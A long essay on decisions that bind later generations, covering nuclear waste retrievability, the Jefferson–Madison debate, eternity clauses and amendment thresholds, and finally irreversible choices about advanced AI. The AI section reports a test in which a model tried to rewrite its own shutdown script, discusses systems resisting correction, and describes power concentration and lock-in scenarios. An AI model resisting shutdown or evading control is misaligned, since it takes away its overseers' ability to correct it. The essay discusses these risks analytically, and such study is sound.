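The Canadian campaigner Gordon Edwards and others would rather not bury the waste at all. They propose "rolling stewardship", in which each generation watches over the waste, repackages it when necessary and trains the next to do the same. Scotland's government prefers to keep its more dangerous waste near the surface and close to the sites that produced it, so that people can monitor and retrieve it. The Netherlands plans to store its waste above ground for at least a century before burying it.

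Storage keeps the package at stage 1, where retrieval is cheapest and anyone can see a leak. It has worked well for decades, and continuing it for another century is a reasonable way to wait for the waste to cool or for better evidence. Indefinite storage is harder because every handover from one generation to the next has to succeed. Suppose people must renew the containers and hand over the task once a century, and each handover succeeds 99% of the time. The chance that all of them succeed is about 90% over 1,000 years and 37% over 10,000. Over 100,000 years, roughly the shortest period for which Onkalo has to isolate its fuel, it is about 1 in 23,000.

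Anyone can reach unattended waste at the surface, but 430 metres of rock still protects people from a buried canister that everyone has forgotten. Supporters of indefinite storage could fairly answer that a failed handover need not be a disaster, because people might recover the knowledge later, and that a buried canister can also fail without anyone noticing. Even so, indefinite storage is a good plan only for a society that expects to remain stable and rich, or to change its mind and bury the waste while it still can.

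### Is an expensive option a real one?

The option value of retrievability depends on whether anyone would ever retrieve the waste. Suppose there is a 2% chance that people discover a fault in a closed repository that will do €100 billion of harm unless they remove the waste. If retrieval costs €33 billion, about as much as Cigéo, the option is worth 0.02 × (100 − 33) = €1.34 billion. Leaving the tunnels open might reduce the cost of retrieval to €10 billion and raise the option's value to €1.8 billion. A government would then be wasting money if it spent more than the difference, €0.46 billion, on keeping them open.

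If the fault would instead do €25 billion of harm, nobody would pay €33 billion to reopen a closed repository and prevent it. The option to prevent the harm is therefore worth nothing in a closed repository, but 0.02 × (25 − 10) = €0.3 billion in an open one. An option that costs billions to use protects against a catastrophe but not against a moderate leak.

Retrieval also depends on someone noticing the fault. The NEA doubts that surface instruments could show much about how a closed repository is changing. If people had only a one-in-four chance of noticing the €100 billion fault, the first option would be worth about €0.34 billion. Doubling that chance would add another €0.34 billion or so, while making retrieval cheaper would add only €0.12 billion. Better monitoring may therefore help later generations more than wider tunnels that make retrieval cheaper.

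From 1967 to 1978, German operators placed about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level waste in Asse, an old salt mine. Water has leaked in since the 1980s, and a 2013 law requires the operator to remove the waste. More than a decade later, the operator is still preparing to start, and the work is expected to cost several billion euros. Asse shows that a rich country may decide to pay for retrieval even when nobody designed the site for it, but also that carrying out the decision can be slow and expensive.

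StocaMine in Alsace is a more worrying precedent for Cigéo, because French officials had promised it would be reversible. From 1999 a company placed about 44,000 tonnes of toxic chemical waste there, in caverns beside a potash mine. A fire stopped the work in 2002. Workers later removed some of the waste, mainly the part containing mercury, but the salt was closing in on the caverns and the danger to them was growing. In 2021 the government chose to seal in the remaining waste, about 42,000 tonnes, despite local fears for the groundwater. The promise came with no fixed date, no money set aside for full retrieval and no independent body that could enforce it.

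Cigéo's design and supervision are much better than StocaMine's, and its clay moves less than salt. But the comparison suggests that the developer should show whether retrieval is a real option or only a reassurance, by publishing an estimate of what it would cost at each stage, who would pay and where the waste would go. Public pressure is one of the main reasons countries adopt retrievability, so residents should know whether the option would be usable in practice.

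### Money, skills, records and markers

Reactor owners usually pay into a fund while they sell electricity, and Posiva has joined Finland's national one. Such funds cover disposal but not normally retrieval centuries later. Once Onkalo closes, responsibility for the fuel passes to the state, so taxpayers would have to pay for retrieval. In theory, the money could be saved in advance. At a real return of 1% a year, €1.7 billion invested today would grow to €33 billion in 300 years. At zero real return, the full €33 billion would have to be set aside today.

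Funds have fallen short much sooner than that. Britain set one up to dismantle its newer reactors, and within two decades the government had to promise it more than £10 billion extra because costs rose faster than the investments. The American waste fund holds over $40 billion, but nobody can spend it without a vote in Congress, and there has been no repository to spend it on since the Yucca Mountain project stopped. Inflation can also wipe out a fund, as it did many German endowments in 1923.

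Retrieving waste from a closed repository would require miners who can work near radiation and engineers who understand containers that nobody has made for centuries. Technical skills can be lost within one career. When the United States set out to refurbish a nuclear warhead around 2000, it found that it could no longer make Fogbank, one of the warhead's materials. Officials had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew it had left. Restoring production took years, even though the original product was still available to study. Regular practice would help preserve the skills needed for retrieval. For instance, operators could withdraw a few real packages every decade while the repository is open.

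**Records.** Posiva must specify and store the essential data for the state to use after closure. That rule is sensible, but the stored data may be wrong. In 2009, only three decades after the last delivery to Asse, the German government announced that the site held about 28 kilograms of plutonium, roughly three times the earlier figure. The collapse of an institution can also interrupt record-keeping, and the NEA gives the breakup of the Soviet Union as a recent example. Keeping copies in several countries, on materials that people can read without a machine, would reduce this risk. Someone should also check the records against the packages while that is still possible.

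**Markers.** A monument above the repository could warn people after the archives are gone. On Japan's north-eastern coast, stones put up after past tsunamis warn people not to build below them. Residents of the village of Aneyoshi obeyed theirs, and the 2011 wave stopped short of their houses. Other communities had built on low ground despite similar stones. Those warnings were at most a few centuries old and in a language that residents could read, while a repository's marker would have to remain understandable as languages change and perhaps survive an ice age. It might also attract treasure hunters, as the tombs of the pharaohs did. Some people conclude that an unmarked site is safer, but then anyone who wanted to retrieve the waste would not know where to dig.

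Records are the cheapest of the four to hand on and the most useful. People with good records can train new experts and raise new money, but money and skill are of little help without records.

### When to close

Keeping a repository open for longer is worthwhile only if people are likely to learn something that would make them act. Manufacturing errors, leaking seals and clay that doesn't perform as expected should mostly show up in the first decades, so each further decade probably brings less benefit without being any less dangerous. If the chance that war or collapse makes people abandon the site is one in a thousand each year, another century of openness carries a risk of about 10%. Water could then flood the unsealed tunnels. Tunnel linings and machinery also age, which makes both retrieval and proper closure harder.

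A town that has lived off the repository for a century may want it to stay open for the jobs, and a government short of money may want to put off paying to close it. Both can present delay as respect for future generations. In France, the repository stays open unless parliament votes to close it.

Swiss nuclear law addresses part of this problem by requiring a small pilot repository, with a representative share of the waste, beside the main one. Engineers can keep monitoring the pilot after they seal the main tunnels, so they don't have to leave the whole repository open to keep learning. This greatly reduces what people lose by closing early, but only if the waste in the pilot behaves like the rest.

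A government could combine this with the French reviews. Operators would seal each section soon after filling it, unless a review had found a specific reason to wait. An independent body would run the reviews and publish beforehand which findings would stop further burial or require retrieval. Once the last package was in place, parliament would have to vote by a fixed date on whether to close the repository. If it voted to keep the repository open, it would also have to fund its care until the next vote. A bankrupt state that has lost interest in the waste could leave the shafts open, so the money for closure should be in the fund before the first canister is buried.

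## Binding later generations through a constitution

An entrenched constitutional rule is hard to change only because the people who wrote it made it so, whereas a sealed repository stays closed because of the rock around it and the cost of reopening it. Later people could ignore the rule at any time, so anyone who wants them to keep it has to explain why they should obey something they never agreed to.

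### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson was the American minister in Paris in 1789, when France was drafting a constitution. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, he argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, meaning that they may use it and take what it produces but do not own it outright. A person who holds land this way cannot burden it with debts that outlast them, because they could then spend the income of several later holders in advance. Jefferson thought the same was true of a whole society, because he held that its rights are only the sum of its members' rights.

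Jefferson first imagined a society in which everyone is born on the same day, comes of age at 21 and dies 34 years later. This generation could take on debts lasting up to 34 years when it came of age, up to 33 years one year later, and so on. Real generations overlap, so he looked for the point at which most of the adults who had made a decision would be dead. He used a table of 23,994 deaths compiled by the French naturalist Buffon. If that many people were born each year and died at the ages in the table, the society would always have 348,417 members over 21. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead 18 years and 8 months later, which he rounded to 19 years. Since the number of adults stays the same, this is also when adults who had no part in the decision begin to outnumber those who did.

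The term depends on how long people live. If adults were spread evenly between the ages of 18 and 80 and everyone died at 80, half would be dead after 31 years.

Jefferson applied the rule first to public debt. In his example, the French under Louis XV borrowed money from Genoa, spent it on food and drink, and promised the lenders 12.5% a year for ever, starting 19 years later. He thought the next generation would owe nothing. He then extended the argument to constitutions and ordinary laws, saying that each expires after 19 years and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

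Jefferson argued that being able to repeal a law does not leave later generations as free as an expiry date would. The two would be equivalent only if a majority could always get its way, and he thought no form of government ensured this, because representation is unequal, factions take over public councils, and bribery and private interests lead representatives astray. When a law is due to expire, its supporters have to organise to save it, whereas if it continues until repealed, its opponents have to organise to end it and may fail even when most people agree with them.

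### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison answered in February 1790 with practical and theoretical objections. He argued that a constitution rewritten every 19 years would lose the respect that comes with age, which he thought helped even the most rational government. Each revision might also create new factions. If people failed to agree on a new constitution before the old one expired, the country would have no government. Even if each renewal had a 95% chance of success, the chance that all five renewals due in 95 years would succeed is only about 77%.

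Letting ordinary laws expire could do even more damage, because most property rights depend on them. Madison expected violent struggles between people who wanted to restore the old distribution of property and people who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, and people would have less reason to work steadily for a distant return.

He also disputed the principle. He argued that the living have a claim to the earth only in its natural state, and that those who benefit from the improvements made by the dead owe something in return. A debt taken on to repel an invasion, for example, may benefit several generations and take more than 19 years to repay. Madison thought later generations should not inherit more obligations than benefits, though he admitted that few national debts would pass this test.

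This argument works better for debts than for constitutional rules. People who inherit a harbour may fairly owe money for it, but that does not mean they have to keep the voting system of the people who built it.

Madison relied mainly on tacit consent to explain why a constitution could bind later generations, and he thought consent could be inferred when people did not object. He argued that Jefferson also needed tacit consent to justify majority rule. In Madison's view, no law of nature binds a minority to the majority's vote, so the members of a society must at some point have agreed to majority rule. People who come of age later never made that agreement. Without tacit consent, each of them would have to accept majority rule expressly, or everyone would have to approve every law again.

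As with Locke's tacit consent, this works only if objecting can change something, and Jefferson had already given reasons to doubt that it can. The philosopher Michael Otsuka imagines a foreign country declaring that its laws apply in the United States but allowing Americans to repeal them by majority vote. Even before repealing these laws, Americans would not think the laws had authority over them.

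### Would expiring laws secure consent?

Jefferson's scheme may not meet his own standard. Agmon (2016), in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, points out that someone who reaches voting age just after a constitution is renewed has to wait almost 19 years to vote on it. By Jefferson's figures, this "lost generation" grows to about half of all adults just before the next vote. Voting every four years would reduce its peak share to about 12%, but would bring more of the instability Madison feared.

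The votes create another group of people who have not consented. In a theory based on individual consent, a majority can bind only those who have agreed to be bound by majority votes. Voting does not prove such agreement. Agmon gives the example of a Palestinian citizen of Israel who never accepted the state's authority but votes to protect his interests. People who do not vote have given even less sign of agreement.

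Jefferson could reply that both groups consent tacitly, or would consent if they were reasonable. But if such consent is enough, it can also justify a constitution that never expires, and the vote every 19 years is unnecessary. Otherwise, his scheme still binds both groups without adequate consent.

Agmon argues convincingly that regular votes would not give everyone a government they had agreed to, but the argument is less convincing as a reason to give up on such votes. On a strict view, a state that lacks one person's consent is as illegitimate as one that lacks everyone's, so a vote that won the agreement of half the population would achieve nothing. Few people would accept this reasoning about other rights. A country that wrongly imprisons ten people is better than one that wrongly imprisons a thousand. Tremmel (2019), in *Whose constitution?*, similarly replies that one lost generation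 is better than many.

### Can a people bind itself?

A different defence accepts that constitutions restrict people and compares this to a person's decision to restrict themselves. In 1979 the social theorist Jon Elster illustrated this with the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the sirens without swimming to his death. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him however much he begged, so the ropes served his own considered wishes. In the same way, a people that knows it may panic or hate a minority can bar itself in advance from removing basic rights.

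The political theorist Stephen Holmes argued that when founders entrench a procedure for making decisions, they make it possible for later generations to govern themselves, much as the rules of chess make it possible to play. A large group of people cannot decide anything without such a procedure, and if it is always open to challenge, whoever loses a vote can demand another vote under different rules. This argument for entrenchment does not depend on anyone becoming irrational.

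*Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) sets out the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's objections to both arguments. Waldron replied to Holmes that choosing a procedure is different from binding oneself, because a procedure leaves people free to reach any decision, while Ulysses ruled one out. He also rejected the comparison with Ulysses because a people is not one person who is sane at first and mad later. Its members disagree sincerely both at the founding and later, and there is no reason to treat the founders' majority as the people's true opinion and a later majority as a fit of madness. Ulysses also gave his crew an exact order, whereas judges have to decide for themselves what words like "dignity" or "equality" require. If the danger is a brief panic, a compulsory delay would deal with it and leave the majority in charge.

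The objection is even stronger when the people bound were not yet born. Ulysses was restrained by his own choice and could be grateful for it later, while the founders of a constitution mostly restrict other people. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his later book *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) reports that he had changed his mind. His friend, the historian Jens Arup Seip, had told him that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster considered this too stark, but closer to the truth than his earlier view.

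Kis defends self-binding without assuming that the founders were wiser or calmer than their descendants. Perfectly rational people still disagree, and they have reason to commit themselves to whichever procedure is more likely to reach good decisions. He also points out that Waldron's objections would count against elected parliaments, which Waldron supports. Members of parliament are a tiny minority of the people, may disagree with the majority, and use their own judgment.

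This argument supports restricting a majority, but it does not show that the founders should choose the restrictions for later generations. That would require a question that an earlier rule settles better than a later majority would. The best candidate is who gets to compete for power, because whoever is in power has an interest in the answer. It is much harder to believe that people in 1789 or 1949 knew better than their descendants how to run an economy.

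### What to entrench

*Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* (Hohnerlein, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Ordinary laws can bind people who voted against them partly because those people may later become the majority and change the laws. A majority that cancelled elections or silenced its opponents would remove that possibility. Entrenching free elections, free speech and the right to assemble therefore protects later generations' power to change everything else. A related argument supports basic rights, since the state must be able to justify its decisions to everyone they affect, including people who will never be in the majority.

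Neither justification covers a national religion, a traditional way of life or a particular economic system. People can reasonably disagree about these, and they can live under one policy now without losing the power to choose another later. Entrenching any of these mainly gives one side an advantage in a continuing argument. Hohnerlein therefore considers entrenching cultural traditions and economic policy more problematic than entrenching the democratic process and respect for individuals.

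Article 79(3), the eternity clause in Germany's Basic Law, mostly passes this test. Besides human dignity and democracy, it protects the division of the country into states and the states' role in making federal law. Its drafters had seen how the Weimar Republic ended. In 1933 Hitler's government used the ordinary procedure for amending the constitution to pass the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. The act received the required two-thirds majority, but the police had kept every Communist member away and stormtroopers surrounded the building.

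The German constitution's permanent protection of dignity and democracy preserves people's ability to govern themselves, but its permanent protection of federalism is harder to defend. There may be good reasons for Germany to have states, but a country can be democratic without states, so later Germans could reasonably want to decide again whether to keep them.

Most unamendable clauses protect something other than rights. Tremmel reports that the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai examined 735 past and present constitutions and found such clauses in 28% of them. None made the whole constitution unamendable. Among constitutions in force since the Second World War, fewer than 30% of these clauses concerned basic rights, and the most common subject was the system of government. More than 100 constitutions protected a republic, while some, including several in Arab countries, protected a monarchy. The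 two kinds of clause cannot both protect a truth about government that everyone must accept, and a people can be free in a republic or under a monarch who has little power.

Even a rule about elections can be a bad choice to entrench. When Chile returned to democracy in 1989–90, it kept a voting system designed under the dictator Augusto Pinochet. Each constituency elected two members, and a party list won both seats only if it received more than twice as many votes as its nearest rival. If one list won 65% of the vote everywhere and its rival won 35%, each would get half of the seats. Changing the system required a four-sevenths vote in both chambers, which the side that benefited from it could usually block. The system lasted until 2015. A constitution can guarantee fair and equal elections without fixing a particular voting system, and courts can then judge whether a new electoral law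 meets that standard.

General wording of this kind also lets a rule adapt to new circumstances. In Neubauer, for example, the German court applied a duty to protect the natural foundations of life, and that duty contains no emissions target. But vague wording transfers power to judges, whom voters cannot remove. A precise rule gives judges less freedom but is more likely to become outdated. Anyone who wants to fix the values of an AI system in advance faces the same choice between general and precise wording.

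### How high to set the threshold

Germany requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber of its parliament for ordinary constitutional amendments. The United States sets a much higher bar. Under Article V of its constitution, two-thirds of both houses of Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the states can call for a convention to propose one. Three-quarters of the states must then ratify it, which now means 38 of 50, so 13 states can block it.

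The 13 least populous U.S. states, enough to block a constitutional amendment, had about 4.4% of the population at the 2020 census. In practice, the blocking states are usually a mix of large and small ones, but they can still represent a fairly small minority. In 1972, Congress proposed an amendment guaranteeing equal rights for women. By the 1982 deadline, 35 states had ratified it, three fewer than required.

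Supporters of high thresholds for constitutional change argue that they force parties to compromise and protect minorities who care strongly about an issue from a majority with only a mild preference. These reasons are strong when people adopt a rule but weaker generations later. If most people no longer support the rule, a high threshold lets the remaining minority impose it on everyone else.

High thresholds also tempt parties to put ordinary policies in the constitution while they have the votes. Hohnerlein describes how Austria's grand coalitions, which often had the necessary majority, passed many amendments that served their own interests. In Hungary in 2010, Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with about 53% of the vote and could then write a new constitution without any other party's support.

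In 2009 Germany added a strict limit on government borrowing to its constitution. After the election of February 2025, parties likely to oppose loosening the limit for defence held just over a third of the seats in the incoming parliament, enough to block an amendment. The larger parties therefore recalled the outgoing parliament and passed the change a week before the new one met. This was lawful, but a parliament that voters had just replaced made a major decision about future debt because the threshold for amending the constitution would have made the change so hard to pass in the new one.

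A rule would be fairer to later generations if repealing it took no more support than adopting it did. The American constitution requires more support to amend than it did to adopt. It took effect once nine of the 13 states, or 69%, had ratified it, and New York's convention approved it by only 30 votes to 27. Amending it requires the approval of 75% of the states.

Some protection against a sudden change of mind is still sensible, and a delay can provide it without a very large majority. For decades, Sweden amended its constitution by two simple majority votes in parliament with a general election between them. This procedure, which is close to the delay Waldron suggested, gives voters a chance to stop a change but does not let a minority block it permanently. It protects an unpopular minority less well than a higher threshold would, which is a reason to keep such a threshold for the rules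 on elections and basic rights.

### How long a rule should last

Article V also protected two provisions from amendment for 20 years, until 1808. One of them prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people. The delegates who drafted the constitution included this to keep South Carolina and Georgia in the union. Congress passed a ban in 1807, and it took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the constitution allowed.

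The expiry date worked as Jefferson wanted such dates to work, because opponents of the trade did not need the agreement of the states that profited from it. But by 1808 traders had brought in tens of thousands more people to be sold. These people had no part in the bargain, and the end of the clause did not free them or their children.

In March 1861 Congress tried to protect slavery permanently. Seven slave states had already declared their secession, and members of Congress hoped to keep the others. The Corwin Amendment would have forbidden any later amendment that gave Congress power to abolish slavery in the states. It passed by 133 votes to 65 in the House and 24 to 12 in the Senate, and Abraham Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to it. Only a few states ratified it before the Civil War made it pointless. In 1865 the states ratified an amendment that abolished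 slavery.

Two-thirds of both houses of Congress supported the Corwin Amendment, but the roughly four million enslaved people had no vote. A large majority of those allowed to vote may be a much smaller share of the people the rule will bind, and people not yet born can never be part of that majority.

Few countries have tried Jefferson's solution of letting the whole constitution expire. A more common approach, used by about 14 American states, is to ask voters regularly whether they want to change it. New York asks its voters every 20 years whether to hold a constitutional convention, and in 2017 they refused by a large majority. The old constitution stays in force if people do nothing, which avoids the gap in government that worried Madison. A vote against a convention is also better evidence that people consent to the constitution than the absence of any vote.

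Tremmel proposes commissions that would meet at fixed intervals to recommend reforms, so that each generation has a say. These would help most where an outdated rule survives only because people have neglected it. They would do little in a country like the United States, where 38 states would still have to ratify a commission's proposals. Regular reviews would be much more useful if the changes they recommend faced a lower threshold for adoption.

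An expiry date suits a rule needed only during a transition, such as a guarantee to a defeated party for its first years out of power. It is a poor choice for a basic right, because a minority that needs protection from the majority would have to persuade the majority to renew that right every few decades.

### The route to revision

People who cannot amend a rule may still be able to replace the whole constitution. Under Article 146 of Germany's constitution, the present constitution will end when one freely chosen by the German people takes effect. Lawyers disagree about whether a new constitution could drop the principles in Article 79(3), but Article 146 at least allows later generations to replace what the founders wrote in 1949. The constitutions of Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador allow an elected assembly to write a new one. Spain and Austria require a referendum for a complete revision.

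Another possible route is to amend the clause that forbids amendment, and then change what it protected. Hohnerlein notes that lawyers in many countries assume an eternity clause also protects itself, but not everyone agrees. Such a rule may not stop a determined parliament. Portugal's constitution of 1976, written after a left-wing revolution, put collective ownership of the main means of production beyond amendment. In 1989, parliament used its ordinary two-thirds procedure to remove that item from the protected list, and Portugal went on to privatise many companies.

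Section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms lets legislatures override some rights without amending the constitution. A legislature must expressly declare that a law applies "notwithstanding" those rights. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it, so voters have a chance to replace the government first, and it cannot override the right to vote. Section 33 gives later majorities wide freedom, but for a long time most politicians outside Quebec were reluctant to use it. Protection that depends on such restraint can disappear without any change to the constitution's text. The reluctance has since weakened, and in 2025 Alberta used the section to end a teachers' strike.

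Judges can also change what a rule means by interpreting it differently. This is often the easiest route where amendment is nearly impossible, and it has kept some old constitutions usable. But it lets a few judges make decisions that should belong to the public, and it can remove good protections as easily as bad ones.

The process for amending a constitution should be easy enough for people to use but still involve the whole public. A popular vote is not enough to protect minorities. In 2009, about 57% of Swiss voters chose to add a ban on building minarets to their constitution. A sensible procedure for the most important rules would combine a referendum after long public debate with an independent court that can still protect basic rights.

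### Do entrenched rules last?

Most constitutions do not last long. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied 935 constitutions adopted since 1789 and estimated a median lifespan of 19 years, which is coincidentally the term Jefferson proposed. If the risk of replacement were constant, it would be about 3.6% a year, and only about one constitution in six would last 50 years. The US constitution, which Madison helped write, is a rare exception.

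The study found that constitutions tend to last longer if many groups helped write them and if they are detailed and fairly easy to amend. The last finding suggests that a very rigid constitution can be fragile, because people who cannot change one part may eventually throw out the whole. These are only correlations, and stable countries may find it easier both to include many groups and to keep their constitutions. A constitution's rules can also outlast the document, since a new constitution often copies much of the old one.

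Unamendable clauses have a mixed record:

| Clause | What it protected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1789 | Slave imports, until 1808 | Observed until it expired |
| United States, 1789 | Each state's equal vote in the Senate, unless the state consents to lose it | Still in force |
| Germany, 1949 | Dignity, democracy and federalism | Still in force |
| Portugal, 1976 | Collective ownership | Removed in 1989 |
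| Honduras, 1982 | A single term for presidents | Set aside by a court in 2015 |

The constitution of Honduras limited presidents to one term and forbade any amendment of that limit. Under another article, anyone who broke the rule or proposed changing it would be removed from office. In 2009 the army expelled President Manuel Zelaya after he tried to hold a poll on rewriting the constitution, which his opponents called an attempt to stay in power. In 2015 the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber declared the limit inapplicable because it violated politicians' rights, including the right to free expression. Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, had dismissed four of the chamber's five judges in 2012. Hernández became president in 2014, and the ruling let him run again in 2017, when he won a disputed election.

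The Honduran clause failed even though nobody amended it. Parliament cannot amend an eternity clause, so anyone who wants to get rid of it has a strong reason to take control of the court instead. The clause also made it dangerous to debate term limits openly. If Hondurans had been able to change the limit by a difficult but lawful procedure, its defenders could at least have fought the change in public.

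Germany's clause has survived, and its constitutional court has never struck down an amendment for violating it. This may mean that the clause deterred governments from trying, or that no German government since 1949 has wanted to abolish democracy. Nobody can tell from this record how well the clause would work when it was most needed. It probably helps by giving judges, officials and voters a clear signal that a government has gone too far, but they still have to be willing to act on it.

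### Legitimacy for people who never voted

No constitutional clause can have the consent of everyone who will live under it, though regular votes reduce this problem. The way a clause was adopted gives later generations some reason to respect it, particularly if all the main groups took part. But someone born in 2049 had no say in a vote held in 1949, however well it was run, so the clause's effect on their own power to decide matters more to them.

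A constitutional clause that guarantees free elections gives power to whoever is alive at the time. Someone who dislikes the government, or even most of the constitution, can use the clause to campaign against them. They cannot easily complain that it subjects them to the dead, because without it they might be subject to whoever last won an election. The guarantee is also useful to people on every side, since nobody knows which party will be out of power in 50 years. The Corwin Amendment, by contrast, would have taken a choice away from later voters for the benefit of slaveholders, and nobody who might be born into slavery could have had a reason to accept it.

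Many clauses fall between these two. Equal votes in the Senate help people in small states take part in government, but they also give Wyoming as many senators as California, which has about 67 times its population. This is harder to change than almost anything else in the constitution, because no state can lose its equal vote without its consent. The clause may have been a fair concession to make in order to create the union. Americans still benefit from the union, so Madison's argument about inherited benefits gives them some reason to keep the bargain. That reason is not permanent, because the states in 1787 could not settle what would be fair for people who had no part in the bargain.

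Uncertainty about the future is a reason to protect fewer things, and to protect them in general terms. Founders who are confident that torture will still be wrong in 200 years can forbid it without much risk, but they cannot be as confident about a debt limit, a form of ownership or a presidential term limit. If they entrench such a rule anyway, they should leave a way to change it that an ordinary majority could use if it lasted.

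Eternity clauses are hardest to judge when their content is good. If people must never be allowed to abolish democracy, it seems right to give them no lawful way to do it. But later generations may need to change how a principle is put into practice, and judges may treat the founders' version as the only one. A clause can avoid this problem by protecting only the core of the principle, such as the right of all adults to choose and remove their government, and leaving the institutions open to change. Such a clause would restrict later generations very little, since it would only stop them from taking that right away from others.

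## Which decisions about advanced AI would be hard to undo

Societies may make a choice about advanced AI gradually, through many product releases, purchases and habits. People who later regret it may be unable to look up what was decided and when, as a parliament can with an eternity clause. Many such decisions would be easy to reverse. The table groups five that would not be by whether the obstacle is physical, economic or political.

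| Decision | Main obstacle to undoing it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Physical: nobody can recall the copies | Has happened many times |
| Building systems that people cannot correct or stop | Physical if the system spreads, political if it gains power | Forecast, with warning signs in tests |
| Letting a small group gain lasting power | Political | Forecast |
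| Depending on AI for essential work | Economic | Under way |
| Giving AI systems final authority | Political, then economic as people lose skills | Forecast |

### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. The Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to *Moonshot AI to make Kimi K3 available for public download* (TechNode, 2026). By September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed K3 among the most capable open-weight models. Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish, because other companies could then host the model on their own machines. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot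 stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

A developer that keeps its weights private can still withdraw a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence for giving any foreign person access to two Anthropic models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how Anthropic disabled both models for every customer worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality. Moonshot could not withdraw K3 this way because its weights are public. Developers also cannot repair published copies. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* reports that thousands of altered models, with every safeguard deliberately removed, are available on the sharing site Hugging Face.

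The harm from releasing a model is limited because the largest models need specialised hardware and a published model loses its advantage as better ones appear. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, which gives defenders a little time to use the closed models first.

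DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published rules for its own releases in December. It will compare each model with others in areas such as cyberattacks and biological risks, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). It can publish a model weaker than the strongest open-weight model, but must show a sufficient safety margin before publishing one at the global frontier. The weakness of this rule is that the standard moves whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model. DeepSeek may then publish stronger models too, without any company having to decide that the new level is safe for the world.

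Withholding weights has its own long-term risk. Thinking Machines, an American company that published a model called Inkling, accepts that "release is irreversible". But in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company also argues that without strong open models, expertise could concentrate in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern the technology.

### Systems that people cannot correct or stop

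An AI system pursuing a goal will usually achieve less if someone switches it off, so it may have a reason to prevent shutdown even if nobody intended this. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown despite such reasons. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that it remains an open question whether anyone can build a corrigible system that is also capable enough to resist.

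Tests have shown early signs of AI resisting shutdown. The research organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Someone running downloaded weights would not have the provider's safeguards and would have to add their own.

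These attempts took place in a test, and operators can still turn off the models they host. Shutdown would become physically impossible if a system copied itself to computers nobody could find, and politically impossible if it controlled so much money or infrastructure, or had so many human supporters, that nobody could act against it.

### Lasting power for a small group

Dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can desert, refuse orders or strike. If AI systems did this work, a ruler could stay in power without anyone's cooperation. The ruling group could be small. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises a 2025 scenario in which developers succeed in making AI do what they want, and power passes by default to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch. In the scenario, this group is too divided to form a crushing dictatorship.

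This is a forecast, and for now it is weakened by the fact that open models trail closed ones by only months, because no group can dominate with a technology that others will soon have. The gap could widen if the leading company's AI speeds up that company's research but not its competitors'.

### Dependence on AI

An organisation that gives work to AI saves money at first, but returning that work to people becomes more expensive each year because experienced staff retire and nobody trains replacements. The American government lost the ability to make Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, in much the same way. An international scientific assessment, covered in Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, describes early findings that reliance on AI tools weakens critical thinking and makes people accept a system's answers without enough scrutiny.

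AI companies are themselves becoming dependent on AI. The evaluation group METR recently estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. A company that stopped using AI in its work would quickly fall behind.

Dependence on AI is more worrying than dependence on electricity, which few people regret, because it can remove the means of reversing other decisions. When Anthropic disabled its two models in June, customers could switch to competing ones. A hospital system that could not function without AI would have no such alternative if a government needed to shut down every model of a dangerous type.

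### Final authority

Legislatures give lasting authority to central banks and courts. This is fairly safe because legislatures can follow what these bodies do, judge whether they do it well and, with enough support, change their powers. Rost asks whether the same would hold for a superintelligent system with authority over a limited area and tests it against six requirements, including accountability and the possibility of correction.

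Such a system would fail four of the six. Better institutions might fix two of these failures by limiting the system's remit and making the arrangement able to withstand shocks. The other two are harder to fix. Citizens might be unable to follow the reasons for decisions that bind them, and might have no effective way to contest a power so much more capable than they are. Rost also points out that the safeguards would weaken together, since people must understand what the system is doing before they can audit it, challenge it or revoke its authority. A legislature could therefore keep the legal right to revoke that authority without ever knowing when to use it.

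Formally handing authority to AI is still a prediction, but authority could also shift gradually without a formal handover. An official who approves every AI recommendation without checking it has already given up the decision in practice.

### Could AI make lock-in permanent?

Lock-in is a state in which institutions, values or holders of power remain very hard to replace for a very long time. Past regimes ended because rulers died, their heirs wanted something different, subordinates rebelled or rivals invaded. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove all these causes.

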